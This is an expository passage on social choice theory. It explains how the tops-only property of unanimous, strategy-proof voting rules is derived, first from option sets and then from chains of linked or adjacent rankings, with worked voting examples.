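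Chen and Wang (2026), in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, list further conditions in the literature, among them Zhou's "abundance" condition, which covers a broad class of quadratic preferences. Their own result holds with only one preference for each peak. Voters choose a point on a sphere and rank the points by their distance from an ideal point, and every unanimous, strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship. The proof relies on the shape of the set of alternatives rather than on a wide range of preferences, as other proofs do.

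## Deriving the property from the options left to each voter

To prove that a rule is tops-only, we must show that a voter cannot change the outcome by reordering the alternatives below her top one. It helps to start with the outcomes she can bring about. Once Ben and Cora have reported, Ana's *option set* contains the alternatives she can obtain by varying her own report. Similarly, once the members of a group H have reported, the option set they leave contains every alternative that the rule selects for at least one combination of reports by the remaining voters.

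Barberà restates strategy-proofness in terms of option sets. A voter's option set contains every alternative she can obtain by changing her own report while the other voters' reports stay fixed, so it does not depend on what she reports. A rule is strategy-proof if and only if, at every profile, each voter gets the best alternative in her option set. If reporting truthfully always gives her that alternative, she cannot gain by lying. If at some profile it gives her a worse one, she can gain by submitting the report that leads to the best one.

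The status quo rule fails this test. When Ben and Cora both name (2,1), Ana's option set is {(1,0), (2,1)}, and she gets the worse of the two if she votes honestly.

Several authors introduced option sets independently in the early 1980s. Weymark attributes much of the later revival of research on strategy-proofness to a 1990 paper in which Barberà and Peleg used option sets to prove a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

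### Intervals and boxes

Suppose three voters choose a park size from 1 to 10 and the rule selects the median of their peaks. Ben reports 2 and Cora reports 7. If Ana reports a peak below 2, the median is 2. If she reports a peak above 7, the median is 7. Otherwise, the median is her own report. Her option set is therefore the interval from 2 to 7.

Now let Ana's true peak be 9. Every single-peaked ranking with peak 9 places 7 above 6, 6 above 5 and so on down to 2, wherever it places size 10. Her best available size is therefore 7 in all these rankings, and so the outcome is always 7. In general, as Weymark (2011) notes, the best point in the interval from x to y for a voter with single-peaked preferences is the median of x, y and her peak.

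With two issues, the options left to a voter form a box instead of an interval. Suppose the town also decides how many days a week the library opens, from 1 to 7, and takes the median on each issue separately. If Ben's peak is (2,3) and Cora's is (7,5), Ana can reach every combination of a park size from 2 to 7 and a number of days from 3 to 5, 18 alternatives in all. Suppose her peak is (9,4), and let (p, d) be any alternative in the box other than (7,4). The park size 7 lies between 9 and p. Four days is her ideal, so 4 lies between her ideal and d. Any multidimensional single-peaked ranking must then place (7,4) above (p, d), so Ana gets (7,4) whatever else her ranking contains.

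The derivation depends on the shape of the option set. In the majority vote between the pool, (1,0), and the court, (0,1), when Ben and Cora split, Ana can choose only between those two alternatives. They do not form a box, and a voter with peak (1,1) may prefer either one.

This suggests a way to derive the tops-only property. If every option set has a shape on which a voter's peak determines her best alternative, a strategy-proof rule can depend only on voters' peaks. The proof must then show that strategy-proofness forces every option set to have that shape.

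### What holds on any common domain

Weymark (2004) carries out this plan for single-peaked preferences on a line, in a form he intended as a template for other domains. The existing proofs were each specific to one model, and many were complicated. He starts from a few facts about any strategy-proof rule whose voters all have the same set of admissible preferences.

Every admissible preference has a best alternative in the range of a strategy-proof rule. Suppose all voters report the same preference P, and let x be the outcome. Let y be any other alternative in the range. The rule selects y at some profile, and we can reach that profile by changing one voter's report at a time. Each voter reports P until her report changes, so by strategy-proofness P never ranks the new outcome above the previous one. The last change produces y, so P does not rank y above x.

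A strategy-proof rule is unanimous within its range, meaning that it selects x whenever x is every voter's favourite among the alternatives it can select. The argument is the one given earlier for unanimous rules. The same argument applies once a group H has reported, because the remaining voters then face a rule for fewer voters that is also strategy-proof and whose range is the option set H leaves them. If they all like x best within that set, the outcome is x.

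It follows that if the members of a group share a favourite x within the range, x is always available to the other voters. They could also report preferences with x on top, and unanimity would then give x.

If the alternatives form a continuum, Weymark must also show that the range and the option sets include their edge points. Suppose a rule could select sizes arbitrarily close to 7 but never 7 itself. A voter with continuous preferences and ideal size 7 would then have no best alternative in the range, which contradicts the first fact. This step requires the domain to be regular, as defined in the previous section. With finitely many alternatives, the edge points need no proof.

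### The proof for single-peaked preferences

Assume now that voters may have any single-peaked preference over a set of sizes and that the range of the rule is an interval, meaning that the range includes every size between any two it contains. The examples below use sizes from 1 to 10.

*Lemma 1. If all members of a group have the same favourite within the range, the option set they leave does not depend on how they rank the other alternatives.*

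It is enough to change one member's ranking. Suppose Ana's favourite is 3 and she has two rankings, P and P′, with 3 on top. If she reports P, she leaves Ben and Cora a set of sizes that contains 8. If she reports P′, she leaves a set that does not contain 8. Both sets contain 3, so the second set has at least one size below 8. Say the largest of these is 6. Let Ben and Cora both have the ranking 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 9, 10. If Ana reports P, they agree that 8 is the best available size, and it is the outcome. If she reports P′, neither 8 nor 7 is available, so they agree on 6, and it is the outcome. Ana prefers 6 to 8 because 6 lies between 3 and 8. When P is her true ranking, she therefore gains by reporting P′, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

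*Lemma 2. The option set that a single voter leaves is an interval.*

Suppose Ana's peak is 9 and her report leaves 4 and 7 available to Ben and Cora, but not 5 or 6. If Ben and Cora both have the ranking 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, their best available size is 4, and the rule selects it. If they both have the ranking 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 4, 3, 2, 1, the rule selects 7. Both rankings have 5 on top, and 5 is in the range because the range has no gaps. By Lemma 1, applied to Ben and Cora as a group, the two rankings therefore leave Ana the same option set, which contains both 4 and 7. A strategy-proof rule must give Ana her best alternative in that set each time, yet she gets 4 in one case and 7 in the other, and she prefers 7. So the gap cannot exist. The mirror-image argument applies if Ana's peak lies below the gap.

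*Lemma 3. The option set that any group leaves is an interval.*

With Ana's report fixed, the other voters face a rule whose range is an interval by Lemma 2. Applying Lemma 2 to this smaller rule shows that the set of options left after Ben's report is also an interval, and the same argument applies to each further member of the group. Weymark takes this step from Barberà and Jackson.

The other voters' rankings leave Ana an interval of sizes she can obtain. If she switches to another ranking with the same peak, her best size in that interval stays the same, and a strategy-proof rule must select it in both cases. We can turn any profile into any other with the same peaks by changing one voter's ranking at a time, and no step changes the outcome. The outcome therefore depends only on the peaks, as the theorem states.

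### Which steps depend on the domain

The first two lemmas require particular preferences. The general facts, the induction in Lemma 3 and the final step work for any domain on which those two lemmas have suitable counterparts.

Lemma 1 requires the domain to contain a preference that has the newly available alternative y on top and, within the set that lacks y, a unique favourite z that everyone with Ana's peak prefers to y. The three-ranking domain from Chatterji and Zeng, with the rankings a c b, b a c and b c a, shows how the lemma can fail without such a preference. If the second voter reports b a c, she leaves the first voter {a, b}. If she reports b c a, she leaves {b, c}. The two reports have the same peak but leave different sets, so the conclusion of Lemma 1 fails. If the first voter could have a ranking with a on top and b above c, the outcome would be a against b a c and b against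 b c a, so a second voter with the true ranking b a c would gain by reporting b c a. Replacing a c b with a b c supplies this missing ranking and makes the domain tops-only.

Lemma 2 needs two preferences that share a favourite outside the option set but have different favourites within it. The voter whose report leaves that set must also prefer one of those two favourites to the other. Weymark's method does not identify which shape to look for, so the shape has to be guessed, and it must be one on which the peak determines the best alternative.

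Lemma 1 extends to multidimensional single-peaked preferences on a finite grid with little change. Suppose Ana's peak is x and one of her two rankings leaves y available while the other does not. Let z be an alternative closest to y among those that lie between x and y on every issue and remain available under the second ranking, where distance is the sum of the distances on each issue. Let the other voters share a ranking that starts with all alternatives between y and z, from nearest to furthest from y, and continues with the rest in order of their distance from y. This ranking is multidimensional single-peaked. Its highest-ranked available alternative is z, because every other alternative between y and z also lies between x and y and is closer to y than z is, so it is unavailable. Ana prefers z to y, so she can again gain by lying.

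### Continuous and separable preferences

Barberà and Peleg (1990) let voters have any continuous preferences over a set of alternatives with a distance defined between them. Every preference on a finite set is continuous, so their setting includes the town with all 720 rankings.

Weymark applies his method to the preferences in this domain that have a unique favourite within the range. Lemma 1 is easier to prove here than on a line because so many preferences are available. If Ana's favourite is x, the other voters can have a "double-peaked" preference that ranks y first and x above everything else at some distance from y. When y is unavailable, they all want x, as Ana does.

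An interval, or any other set with at least two members, no longer works as an option set if it omits some alternative β of the range, because two preferences with β on top can have different favourites in that set. That leaves only single alternatives and the whole range. To prove that each voter leaves one of these, suppose Ana's favourite is γ and her report leaves γ and α available but not β. If Ben and Cora both like β best and α next, the outcome is α. If they both like β best and γ next, the outcome is γ. By Lemma 1, they leave Ana the same set in both cases, so she would have to get γ both times, which contradicts the first outcome.

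The tops-only property follows for a range of any size. If a voter has only one option, she has nothing to choose, and if her options are the whole range, her best option is her top by definition.

With two voters and at least three alternatives in the range, dictatorship now follows. Suppose one of Ana's reports, with favourite x, leaves Ben only x, while another, with favourite w, leaves him the whole range. By Lemma 1, x and w are different, and how Ana ranks the alternatives below w does not affect what she leaves Ben. Suppose, then, that she truly ranks w first, x second and a third alternative v lower, and that v is Ben's favourite. She gets v if she reports honestly and x, which she prefers, if she submits the report with x on top. This violates strategy-proofness, so the two kinds of report cannot both occur. Either all Ana's reports leave Ben only her own favourite, and she is the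 dictator, or all of them leave him the whole range, and Ben is. With only two alternatives there is no v, so this argument does not rule out majority voting and similar rules.

Le Breton and Weymark (1999) consider decisions on several issues, where each position can be any number and preferences are continuous and separable with a unique best alternative. They use a shape they call a *coordinate hyperplane*, in which some issues can take any position and the positions on the others are fixed. For example, if Ana alone decides the park's budget and Ben alone decides the library's, Ana's options are every park budget combined with the library budget Ben chose. Because her preferences are separable, her best option includes the park budget from her overall best alternative, whatever Ben chose.

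An interval of park budgets would not work as a voter's option set, because a separable preference need not be single-peaked on each issue. A voter whose ideal is 4 million and who can choose any budget from 0 to 3 million may prefer 1 million to 3 million. If preferences on each issue are also single-peaked, option sets can be boxes, with an interval for each issue.

Weymark lists four more domains over several issues for which his method works:

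- separable quadratic preferences,
- separable star-shaped preferences,
- multidimensional single-peaked preferences on a grid,
- separable preferences over yes/no issues.

Other authors had already proved the tops-only property for each of these domains, provided that the rule can select every alternative. For the quadratic and star-shaped preferences, y can no longer be an arbitrary alternative outside the smaller option set, so the proof of Lemma 1 needs some care. The method has worked on several different domains, but the constructions for Lemma 2 can be intricate, as Weymark says of the one in his paper with Le Breton.

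### Removing Moulin's assumption

Moulin's description of the strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences covered only rules that depend only on voters' peaks. Barberà and Jackson (1991), in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions for Economies with Pure Public Goods*, published in a journal in 1994, describe the complete class without that assumption and without requiring the range to be an interval. They first consider only voters whose preferences are single-peaked on the range itself. Under majority voting between sizes 1 and 3, for instance, a voter with peak 2 who prefers 3 to 1 is treated as having top 3. On these preferences, every strategy-proof rule depends only on the tops within the range. Weymark's proof gives the same result, because the range has no gaps once the alternatives outside it are ignored.

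Ching (1998), in *Strategy-Proofness and "Median Voters"*, replaces Moulin's assumption with continuity, which means that small changes in preferences lead to small changes in the outcome. He shows that the strategy-proof, continuous rules are exactly a family of generalized medians. The range of a continuous rule has no gaps, because a rule with a gap in its range has to jump across it somewhere. By Weymark's equivalence, a strategy-proof rule whose range is an interval is tops-only, so Ching's rules depend only on voters' peaks even though he does not assume this.

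Barberà and Jackson's result on one public good also settles a case with several. Suppose the town chooses budgets for the park and the library, and voters may have any continuous preferences with an ideal point and strictly convex sets of better alternatives, including preferences that are not separable. Zhou had earlier indicated that, with these preferences, every strategy-proof rule without a dictator has a one-dimensional range. For example, the town could fix the library's budget and vote on the park's. Barberà and Jackson can therefore use their one-dimensional result to complete the description of strategy-proof rules for any number of public goods.

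### Gaps and ties

When the range has a gap, a voter may be indifferent between the gap's two edges, and the rule must then break the tie. Barberà and Jackson show that tie-breaking depends only on tops except at a limited set of profiles. But Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, point out that Barberà and Jackson's description does not fully specify which tie-breaking rules are admissible.

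Massó and Moreno de Barreda fully describe the strategy-proof rules for voters who rank alternatives only by distance from an ideal point. The peak then determines the whole preference, so every rule is tops-only, but gaps in the feasible set allow rules that are strategy-proof here and not on the larger single-peaked domain. Suppose a road runs from kilometre 0 to kilometre 10 and the town cannot build between 4 and 8. The town takes the median of three reported sites, moves it to the nearer edge if it falls in the gap, and chooses 4 if the median is exactly 6. With peaks at 1, 5 and 9, the outcome is 4. The voter with peak 5 has no reason to misreport if she cares only about distance. If she prefers 8 to 4 for another reason, such as a better bus connection, she can report 7 and get 8.

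Ties can also occur when the range has no gap, as with the dictator who likes two alternatives equally. De, Panda and Pramanik (2026) study a simple kind of tie in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*. A group chooses a level between 0 and 1, and each voter either has single-peaked preferences or is indifferent between all levels. An indifferent voter may represent someone who abstains. Tops-only here means that the outcome depends only on who is indifferent and on the peaks of the others.

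One of their examples is a rule that selects Ana's peak unless she is indifferent, in which case Ben chooses between 0 and 1. The rule can select every level from 0 to 1 and is strategy-proof, and no group of voters can misreport in a way that benefits all of them. Yet when Ana is indifferent and Ben's peak is 0.5, the outcome depends on whether he prefers 0 or 1. Lemma 2 fails because an indifferent Ana leaves Ben the option set {0, 1}, which is not an interval even though the rule's range is. The lemma's proof requires Ana to prefer one edge of the gap to the other, but here she is indifferent between them.

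De and colleagues show that efficiency is enough to restore the tops-only property. Once the set of indifferent voters is fixed, the others face an efficient, strategy-proof rule on ordinary single-peaked preferences, and such a rule is tops-only by Weymark's theorem. A rule that lets Ben choose only between 0 and 1 is not efficient, since he would prefer 0.5 to either and no one else would be worse off.

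With at least three voters, efficiency can be replaced with two other conditions. The rule must be able to select every level, and no two voters may be able to misreport jointly so that one gains and the other does not lose. Ana and Ben violate the second condition in the example, because Ana can help Ben by reporting a peak of 0.5 without making herself worse off. The remaining rules choose a fixed target level if it lies between the lowest and the highest peak, and otherwise the peak closest to it. If everyone is indifferent, they choose a fixed default.

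The condition on pairs is a restrictive way to obtain the tops-only property, as it excludes even the median of three peaks. If Ana's peak is 0, Ben's is 1 and Cora is indifferent, Cora can make the median either 0 or 1 by reporting that value as her peak.

*Strategy-proof voting on the full preference domain* (Larsson and Svensson, 2006) allows voters any preferences, including ties, and describes the strategy-proof rules as combinations of sequential dictatorship and a form of voting by committees. In a sequential dictatorship, one voter narrows the choice to her favourites, the next voter chooses among those, and so on.

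### Lotteries and private goods

If the alternatives are lotteries and voters have expected-utility preferences, the domain is not regular. Lemma 1 relies on preferences that have y as their unique favourite, and none exist when y is a mixed lottery. Weymark notes that two papers from 2002, one by Ehlers, Peters and Storcken and the other by Dutta, Peters and Sen, still prove tops-only theorems for rules that use chance.

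Private goods violate the assumption that all voters have the same set of admissible preferences. If a group divides a stock of goods and each member cares only about her own share, Ana ranks divisions by her share and Ben by his, so their admissible preferences differ. Unanimity within the range, which all the lemmas use, then places little restriction on the rule, because members who all want large shares never agree on a best division. Sprumont and Serizawa have proved tops-only theorems for models with private goods, but with arguments specific to those models.

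Bonifacio (2025), in *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences*, derives a related property for rules that divide several goods at once. In one example, three agents share 12 units of one good and 15 of another. A rule has this property, called *own-peak-only*, if an agent's share stays the same whenever she changes her preference but not her peak.

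| Agent | Ideal share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 2) | (2, 4) |
| Ben | (4, 7) | (4, 7) |
| Cora | (8, 4) | (6, 4) |

The three want 14 units of the first good, more than is available, so the rule caps each share at 6. They want 13 units of the second, less than is available, so the rule gives everyone at least 4. This is the *uniform rule*, applied to each good separately. Given Ana's and Ben's peaks, Cora can obtain between 4 and 6 units of the first good and between 4 and 6.5 of the second, in any combination. Her option set is again a box, and if her preferences over her own share are multidimensional single-peaked, her peak alone determines that (6, 4) is the best point in it. Strategy-proof, own-peak-only rules always give each person a box-shaped option set.

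Bonifacio proves that a strategy-proof rule is own-peak-only if it satisfies two further conditions. The first, a version of unanimity, requires that everyone get her ideal share if the ideal shares add up exactly to the supply of every good. The second, *replacement monotonicity*, requires that if a change in one agent's preference gives her at least as much of some good as before, no other agent gets more of that good.

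Suppose there are only two agents, Ana and Ben, and that when Ana changes her preference but not her peak, her share of some good falls and Ben's rises. Bonifacio constructs another profile at which each would have to get the larger of their two amounts, which is impossible because together these exceed the supply. With more agents, the proof needs replacement monotonicity to control what happens to everyone else's share. This property also ensures that an agent cannot change the others' shares without changing their own, so the whole division depends only on the peaks.

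For a single good, every efficient and strategy-proof rule is own-peak-only. With several goods, Bonifacio shows that no strategy-proof, efficient rule treats agents with the same preferences equally, so assuming efficiency would exclude the uniform rule. He defends replacement monotonicity mainly on technical grounds and concedes that it is strong and that its economic meaning is unclear with several goods.

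## Deriving the property from chains of neighbouring preferences

The option-set method requires guessing the right shape of option set for each new domain. If there are finitely many alternatives and rankings have no ties, inspecting the list of admissible rankings is often enough. The conditions in this section concern only that list, so a computer could check them.

### Linked alternatives

Two alternatives *a* and *b* are *linked* if one admissible ranking has *a* first and *b* second, and another has *b* first and *a* second. If voters have single-peaked preferences over park sizes 1 to 10, sizes 7 and 8 are linked, but 6 and 8 are not.

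Chatterji and Sen give one sufficient condition for the tops-only property with two voters and another with any number of voters. The two-voter condition, *Property T*, requires that in every admissible ranking, each alternative other than the peak is linked to some alternative ranked above it. On a minimally rich domain with this property, every unanimous, strategy-proof rule for two voters is tops-only. *A Sufficient Condition for the Tops-Only Property of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions* (Zeng, 2011) repeats the proof, which combines links with option sets.

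Let Ana's ranking be P, with peak a. Suppose x is available to Ben when Ana reports P, and let z be an alternative linked to x that Ana ranks above x.

1. *P also leaves z available.* If it did not, Ben would get x when he ranks z first and x second. Ana could then report a ranking with z on top and get z by unanimity, and she prefers z to x.
2. *Any report of Ana's that leaves z available also leaves x available.* Suppose P′ leaves z but not x. If Ben ranks x first and z second, he gets x when Ana reports P and z when she reports P′. An Ana with the true ranking P would gain by reporting P′.

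By Property T, some alternative above x is linked to x, another above that one is linked to it, and so on up to the peak a. By the first fact, P leaves all of them available. Let P′ be any other ranking with peak a. It leaves a available by unanimity, so by the second fact it leaves the next alternative down the chain available, and so on down to x. The same argument works with P and P′ exchanged, so Ben has the same options under both rankings and gets the same outcome. In the park example, the chain from size 8 to a voter's peak at 3 runs through 7, 6, 5 and 4.

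If we draw the alternatives as points and join each linked pair, we get a graph. Chatterji and Sen give an algorithm that builds tops-only domains from any connected graph on the alternatives. Property T suggests one way to do this for two voters, which is to start a ranking at any point and add the others one at a time, each joined to a point already ranked. With four library sites in a row or on a tree, this produces the single-peaked rankings. It produces 16 rankings if the sites lie on a circle, and all 24 if every pair is joined.

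For more than two voters, Chatterji and Sen use a more complicated condition called Property T*. According to Chatterji and Zeng, it excludes some well-known domains, such as the largest single-crossing ones.

### Linked domains

Aswal, Chatterji and Sen proved in 2003 that every unanimous, strategy-proof rule on a *linked* domain is a dictatorship. A domain is linked if we can list the alternatives so that the first two are linked and each later one is linked to at least two before it.

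An example with three alternatives a, b and c, all linked to one another, shows why. Suppose Ana ranks a first and b second, while Ben ranks b first and a second. Each can get the other's peak by reporting it as their own, so the outcome is a or b. Say it is a.

Now suppose Ana would lose the corresponding contest between a and c, meaning that the outcome is c when she ranks a first and c second and Ben ranks c first and a second. Let Ben instead rank b first and c second.

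- If Ana reports a first and b second, the outcome is a. She can secure b, so it must be a or b, and if it were b, Ben could also have obtained b in the first contest.
- If Ana reports a first and c second, the outcome is c. Ben can secure c, so it must be b or c, and Ana can secure c, so it must be a or c.

If Ana won with a against b but not against c, she could gain by naming b as her second choice when she truly ranks a first and c second. Strategy-proofness rules this out, so if she wins with a against b, she also wins with a against c. Steps of this kind extend one voter's power from one alternative to another.

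Some linked domains lack Property T, so Zeng generalises it. One of his examples has 12 rankings of the alternatives 1 to 5. Alternatives 1 to 4 form a linked group, but 5 is linked only to 4. The only ranking with 5 on top, 5 4 1 2 3 (from best to worst), violates Property T because 1 is linked to neither 5 nor 4. The domain is still tops-only for two voters because one voter dictates within the linked group, which makes up for the missing link.

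If the domain gains a single ranking, with 1 first and 5 second, it is no longer tops-only. In one almost dictatorship, Ben chooses between 4 and 5 when Ana's peak is 5. Before the addition, every voter with a peak other than 5 preferred 4 to 5, so Ben's peak determined his choice. With the new ranking, Ben may prefer either one if his peak is 1, so the outcome no longer depends only on the peaks.

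### Swaps and isolated pairs

Chatterji and Zeng (2018) use a different condition that works for any number of voters and also for rules that use chance. The first of its two parts, the *Interior Property*, concerns rankings with the same peak. Two rankings are *adjacent* if they differ only by the swap of one neighbouring pair, as 2 1 3 4 and 2 3 1 4 do. A domain has the Interior Property if any two admissible rankings with the same peak are joined by a chain of admissible rankings that all have that peak, each adjacent to the next.

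On such a domain, a rule is tops-only if no voter can change the outcome by swapping one neighbouring pair below her peak. If Ana ranks x just above y and swaps them, every other pair keeps its order. By the flipped-pair argument, the outcome under a strategy-proof rule then either stays the same or changes from x to y.

The Interior Property is not sufficient for the tops-only property. The domain with the rankings a c b, b a c and b c a satisfies it, since the two rankings with peak b are adjacent, but this domain also admits the unanimous, strategy-proof rule described earlier, whose outcome depends on preferences below the peak. The second part of the condition concerns how the other voters' rankings relate to one another.

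Two alternatives x and y are *isolated* in a pair of rankings if, for some number k, both rankings have the same set of alternatives in their first k places and exactly one of x and y is in that set. The order within the set may differ. In 2 3 1 4 and 3 2 4 1, for instance, sizes 3 and 1 are isolated because both rankings have 2 and 3 in their first two places. In a c b and b a c, the alternatives a and c are not isolated, although both rankings place a above c. The rankings have different alternatives in first place (a and b) and different sets in their first two places ({a, c} and {a, b}).

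Suppose Ben has two possible rankings, Q and Q′, with the same set B in their first k places. In both rankings, he prefers everything in B to everything outside it. A strategy-proof rule must therefore select an alternative in B for both reports or for neither. Otherwise, he could misreport to bring the outcome into B.

*Lemma. Let P and P′ be adjacent rankings of Ana's that differ in the order of x and y, and let x and y be isolated in Ben's rankings Q and Q′. If Ana's swap does not change the outcome when Ben reports Q, it does not change it when he reports Q′.*

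Suppose P ranks x above y and B contains x but not y. If the swap changed the outcome when Ben reports Q′, the outcome would be x when Ana reports P and y when she reports P′. Ben's choice between Q and Q′ cannot move the outcome into or out of B, so when he reports Q, the outcome would also be in B for P and outside B for P′. This contradicts the assumption that Ana's swap has no effect when Ben reports Q. The same argument applies if B contains y but not x.

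### The three-ranking domain, line by line

If we replace a c b with a b c, the domain consists of a b c, b a c and b c a. Ben can swap a and c without changing his peak. We have to show that this swap never affects the outcome of a unanimous, strategy-proof rule for two voters.

1. If Ana reports b a c or b c a, the outcome is b for both of Ben's rankings, by unanimity.
2. Her rankings b a c and a b c both begin with a and b in some order, so a and c are isolated in them.
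3. By the lemma, with the two voters' roles exchanged, Ben's swap has no effect when Ana reports a b c either.
4. The same argument applies to Ana's swaps, and only one ranking has peak a, so the rule is tops-only.

Step 2 is the one that fails in the original domain.

If one voter has peak a and the other has peak b, the outcome can't be c, because the voter with peak a could get b instead. The outcome may be a or b, and may depend on which voter has which peak. That gives four rules for two voters: Ana decides, Ben decides, a wins if it is either voter's peak, and b wins if it is either voter's peak.

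### The theorem

Longer proofs apply the lemma repeatedly. A domain has the *Exterior Property* if any two admissible rankings that have different peaks and both place x above y are connected by a chain of admissible rankings in which x and y are isolated in each consecutive pair. Consecutive rankings in the chain need not be adjacent.

*Theorem. On a domain with the Interior and Exterior Properties, every unanimous, strategy-proof rule is tops-only.*

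Chatterji and Zeng prove this by induction on the number of voters. With one voter, unanimity means the outcome is her peak. Now suppose the theorem holds for fewer than n voters, and consider a rule for n voters. Hold the reports of everyone except Ana and Ben fixed, and write f(P, Q) for the outcome when Ana reports P and Ben reports Q. By the Interior Property, it is enough to show that f(P, Q) = f(P′, Q) whenever P and P′ are adjacent rankings with the same peak.

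*Ana and Ben report the same ranking.* If they always do so, they act as one voter, and we have a rule for n − 1 voters. This smaller rule is unanimous, and it is strategy-proof because Ana and Ben can switch from P to P′ one at a time, and neither switch leads to an outcome that P ranks higher than the one before. By the induction hypothesis, the smaller rule is tops-only.

If Ben's ranking Q has the same peak as P, then f(P, P), f(P′, P′) and f(Q, Q) are all the same alternative, say o. f(P, Q) cannot be below o in P, since Ana would then gain by reporting Q and getting o. It cannot be above o in P either, since Ben would then gain by reporting Q when his true ranking is P and Ana also reports P. So f(P, Q) = o, and the same argument gives f(P′, Q) = o.

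*Ben's ranking Q has a different peak.* Suppose Ana swaps x and y, and that P and Q both place x above y. If Q instead places y above x, the same argument works with P′ in place of P. The Exterior Property gives a chain from P to Q in which x and y stay isolated. When Ben reports P, the first ranking in the chain, his peak is the same as Ana's, so her swap has no effect. By the lemma, it also has no effect when he reports the next ranking, and so on until he reports Q.

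Suppose, for example, that voters have single-peaked preferences over sizes 1 to 4, Ana switches between 2 1 3 4 and 2 3 1 4, and Ben's ranking is 4 3 2 1. He ranks 3 above 1, so the chain starts at 2 3 1 4:

2 3 1 4 → 3 2 1 4 → 3 4 2 1 → 4 3 2 1

The first two rankings begin with 2 and 3 in some order, the second and third both have 3 on top, and the last two begin with 3 and 4. The sets {2, 3}, {3} and {3, 4} all contain 3 and not 1, so Ana's swap can't affect the outcome.

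### What changes when rules use chance

The theorem holds for lottery rules too. As before, strategy-proofness means that, for every k, no misreport can raise the total probability of a voter's k best alternatives. If two rankings have the same set in their first k places, this total must therefore be the same for both reports. Swapping adjacent alternatives x and y changes only one of these sets, so it can only move probability between x and y.

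The lemma now concerns the total probability of B rather than whether the outcome is in B. Suppose that, when Ben reports Q′, Ana's swap moves a probability of 0.1 from x to y. Since B contains x and not y, its total probability falls by 0.1. B has the same total probability whether Ben reports Q or Q′, so the swap would also lower it by 0.1 when he reports Q. This contradicts the assumption that the swap changes nothing when he reports Q. The induction now compares total probabilities for each k instead of comparing with o. Two lotteries with the same total for every k are identical.

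Property T does not extend to lotteries in this way. Chatterji and Zeng's domain of 14 rankings, which is tops-only for deterministic rules but not for lottery rules, has Property T. Writing 1 for a₁ and so on, the rankings are these:

| Peak | Rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 5 4, 1 3 2 5 4, 1 5 3 4 2 |
| 2 | 2 1 3 5 4, 2 3 1 5 4, 2 4 3 5 1 |
| 3 | 3 1 2 4 5, 3 2 1 5 4, 3 4 2 1 5 |
| 4 | 4 2 3 5 1, 4 3 2 5 1, 4 5 3 2 1 |
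| 5 | 5 1 4 2 3, 5 4 1 2 3 |

The domain is linked because 1 is linked to 2, 3 to 1 and 2, 4 to 2 and 3, and 5 to 1 and 4. Every unanimous, strategy-proof, deterministic rule on this domain is therefore a dictatorship.

The lottery rule depends on preferences below the peaks only when the first voter's peak is 3 and the second's is 5. It then gives a different lottery for 3 2 1 5 4 than for the other two rankings with peak 3. If a voter's true ranking is 3 2 1 5 4, reporting either of the others moves 1/4 from 2 to 1 and 1/4 from 5 to 4, and both shifts are to alternatives she likes less. If her true ranking is 3 1 2 4 5, reporting 3 2 1 5 4 reverses these shifts, which is also worse for her. If it is 3 4 2 1 5, the same misreport has the same effect, which can be regrouped as moving 1/4 from 4 to 2 and 1/4 from 1 to 5, again to alternatives she likes less. Chatterji and Zeng check 16 kinds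 of misreport by either voter and find that each moves probability only towards alternatives the voter likes less.

Both parts of their condition fail here. No two of the three rankings with peak 3 are adjacent. The Exterior Property fails for 5 and 4, for example between 3 2 1 5 4 and 5 1 4 2 3. Five of the rankings end in 5 4, so their only set of top alternatives that contains 5 but not 4 is {1, 2, 3, 5}. No other ranking has these four alternatives in its first four places, so a chain that keeps 5 and 4 isolated can't leave these five rankings.

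Chatterji and Zeng could not determine whether Property T*, the condition for any number of voters, is sufficient for lottery rules.

### Domains with a single issue

For many one-issue domains, the chains can consist entirely of swaps. Sato's 2013 condition for such domains requires that, for any two admissible rankings and any pair x and y, a chain of adjacent admissible rankings joins the two rankings and changes the order of x and y at most once. If both rankings place x above y, the order of x and y never changes along this chain. Two adjacent rankings isolate every pair except the swapped one, so x and y stay isolated throughout, and the Exterior Property follows. The Interior Property does not follow from Sato's condition and must be checked separately.

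Chatterji and Zeng list four kinds of domain that meet both conditions:

- all rankings of the alternatives
- single-peaked preferences
- single-dipped preferences, where a voter has a worst position on a line and likes positions better the further they lie from it on either side, as with the site of a rubbish tip
- single-crossing preferences

The single-crossing case is easiest to see in an example from Panda and colleagues with seven rankings:

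1 2 3 4, 2 1 3 4, 2 3 1 4, 3 2 1 4, 3 2 4 1, 3 4 2 1, 4 3 2 1

Each ranking is adjacent to the next, each of the six pairs changes order exactly once, and rankings with the same peak appear consecutively. Both properties follow from going through the list one ranking at a time.

Single-dipped domains show that the theorem does not need minimal richness. A voter with single-dipped preferences on a line always ranks one of the two ends first, so no position in between is anyone's peak. Chatterji and Sen also extend their results partly to domains that are not minimally rich. Two of their examples, one with preferences "in between" others and one due to Kelly, fail the Interior and Exterior Properties. In both, a unanimous, strategy-proof deterministic rule never selects an alternative that is not the peak of any preference in the domain. Once Chatterji and Zeng delete these alternatives from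 the rankings, the two properties hold.

### Tops-only domains that fail the conditions

The Interior and Exterior Properties are sufficient but not necessary. Chatterji and Zeng give ten rankings of four alternatives that violate both. Three of these rankings have alternative 2 on top: 2 1 3 4, 2 3 1 4 and 2 4 1 3. The last is not adjacent to either of the others. The domain is still tops-only, even for lottery rules, because it is linked and alternative 2 is linked to all the others. On any domain with these two features, every unanimous, strategy-proof lottery rule is a random dictatorship, which depends only on peaks. In the domain of 14 rankings, no alternative is linked to all the others.

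A weaker version of the Exterior Property is enough for the theorem. Chatterji and Zeng could not prove that the Exterior Property is sufficient without the Interior Property, but they found no domain that has only the Exterior Property and is not tops-only. They also could not show that every minimally rich domain with both properties has Property T, although all the commonly studied ones do.

### Critical spots

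If every ranking with peak x puts y second, and some ranking with another peak puts x above y, the Exterior Property fails, and often the tops-only property does too. In a ranking with peak x, the only set of top alternatives that contains x but not y is {x}, and only rankings with peak x share that set. So no chain that keeps x and y isolated can lead from a ranking with peak x to one with another peak. The domain a c b, b a c, b c a fits this pattern, with a as x and c as y. Zeng's domain also fits it after he adds the thirteenth ranking, with 5 as x and 4 as y.

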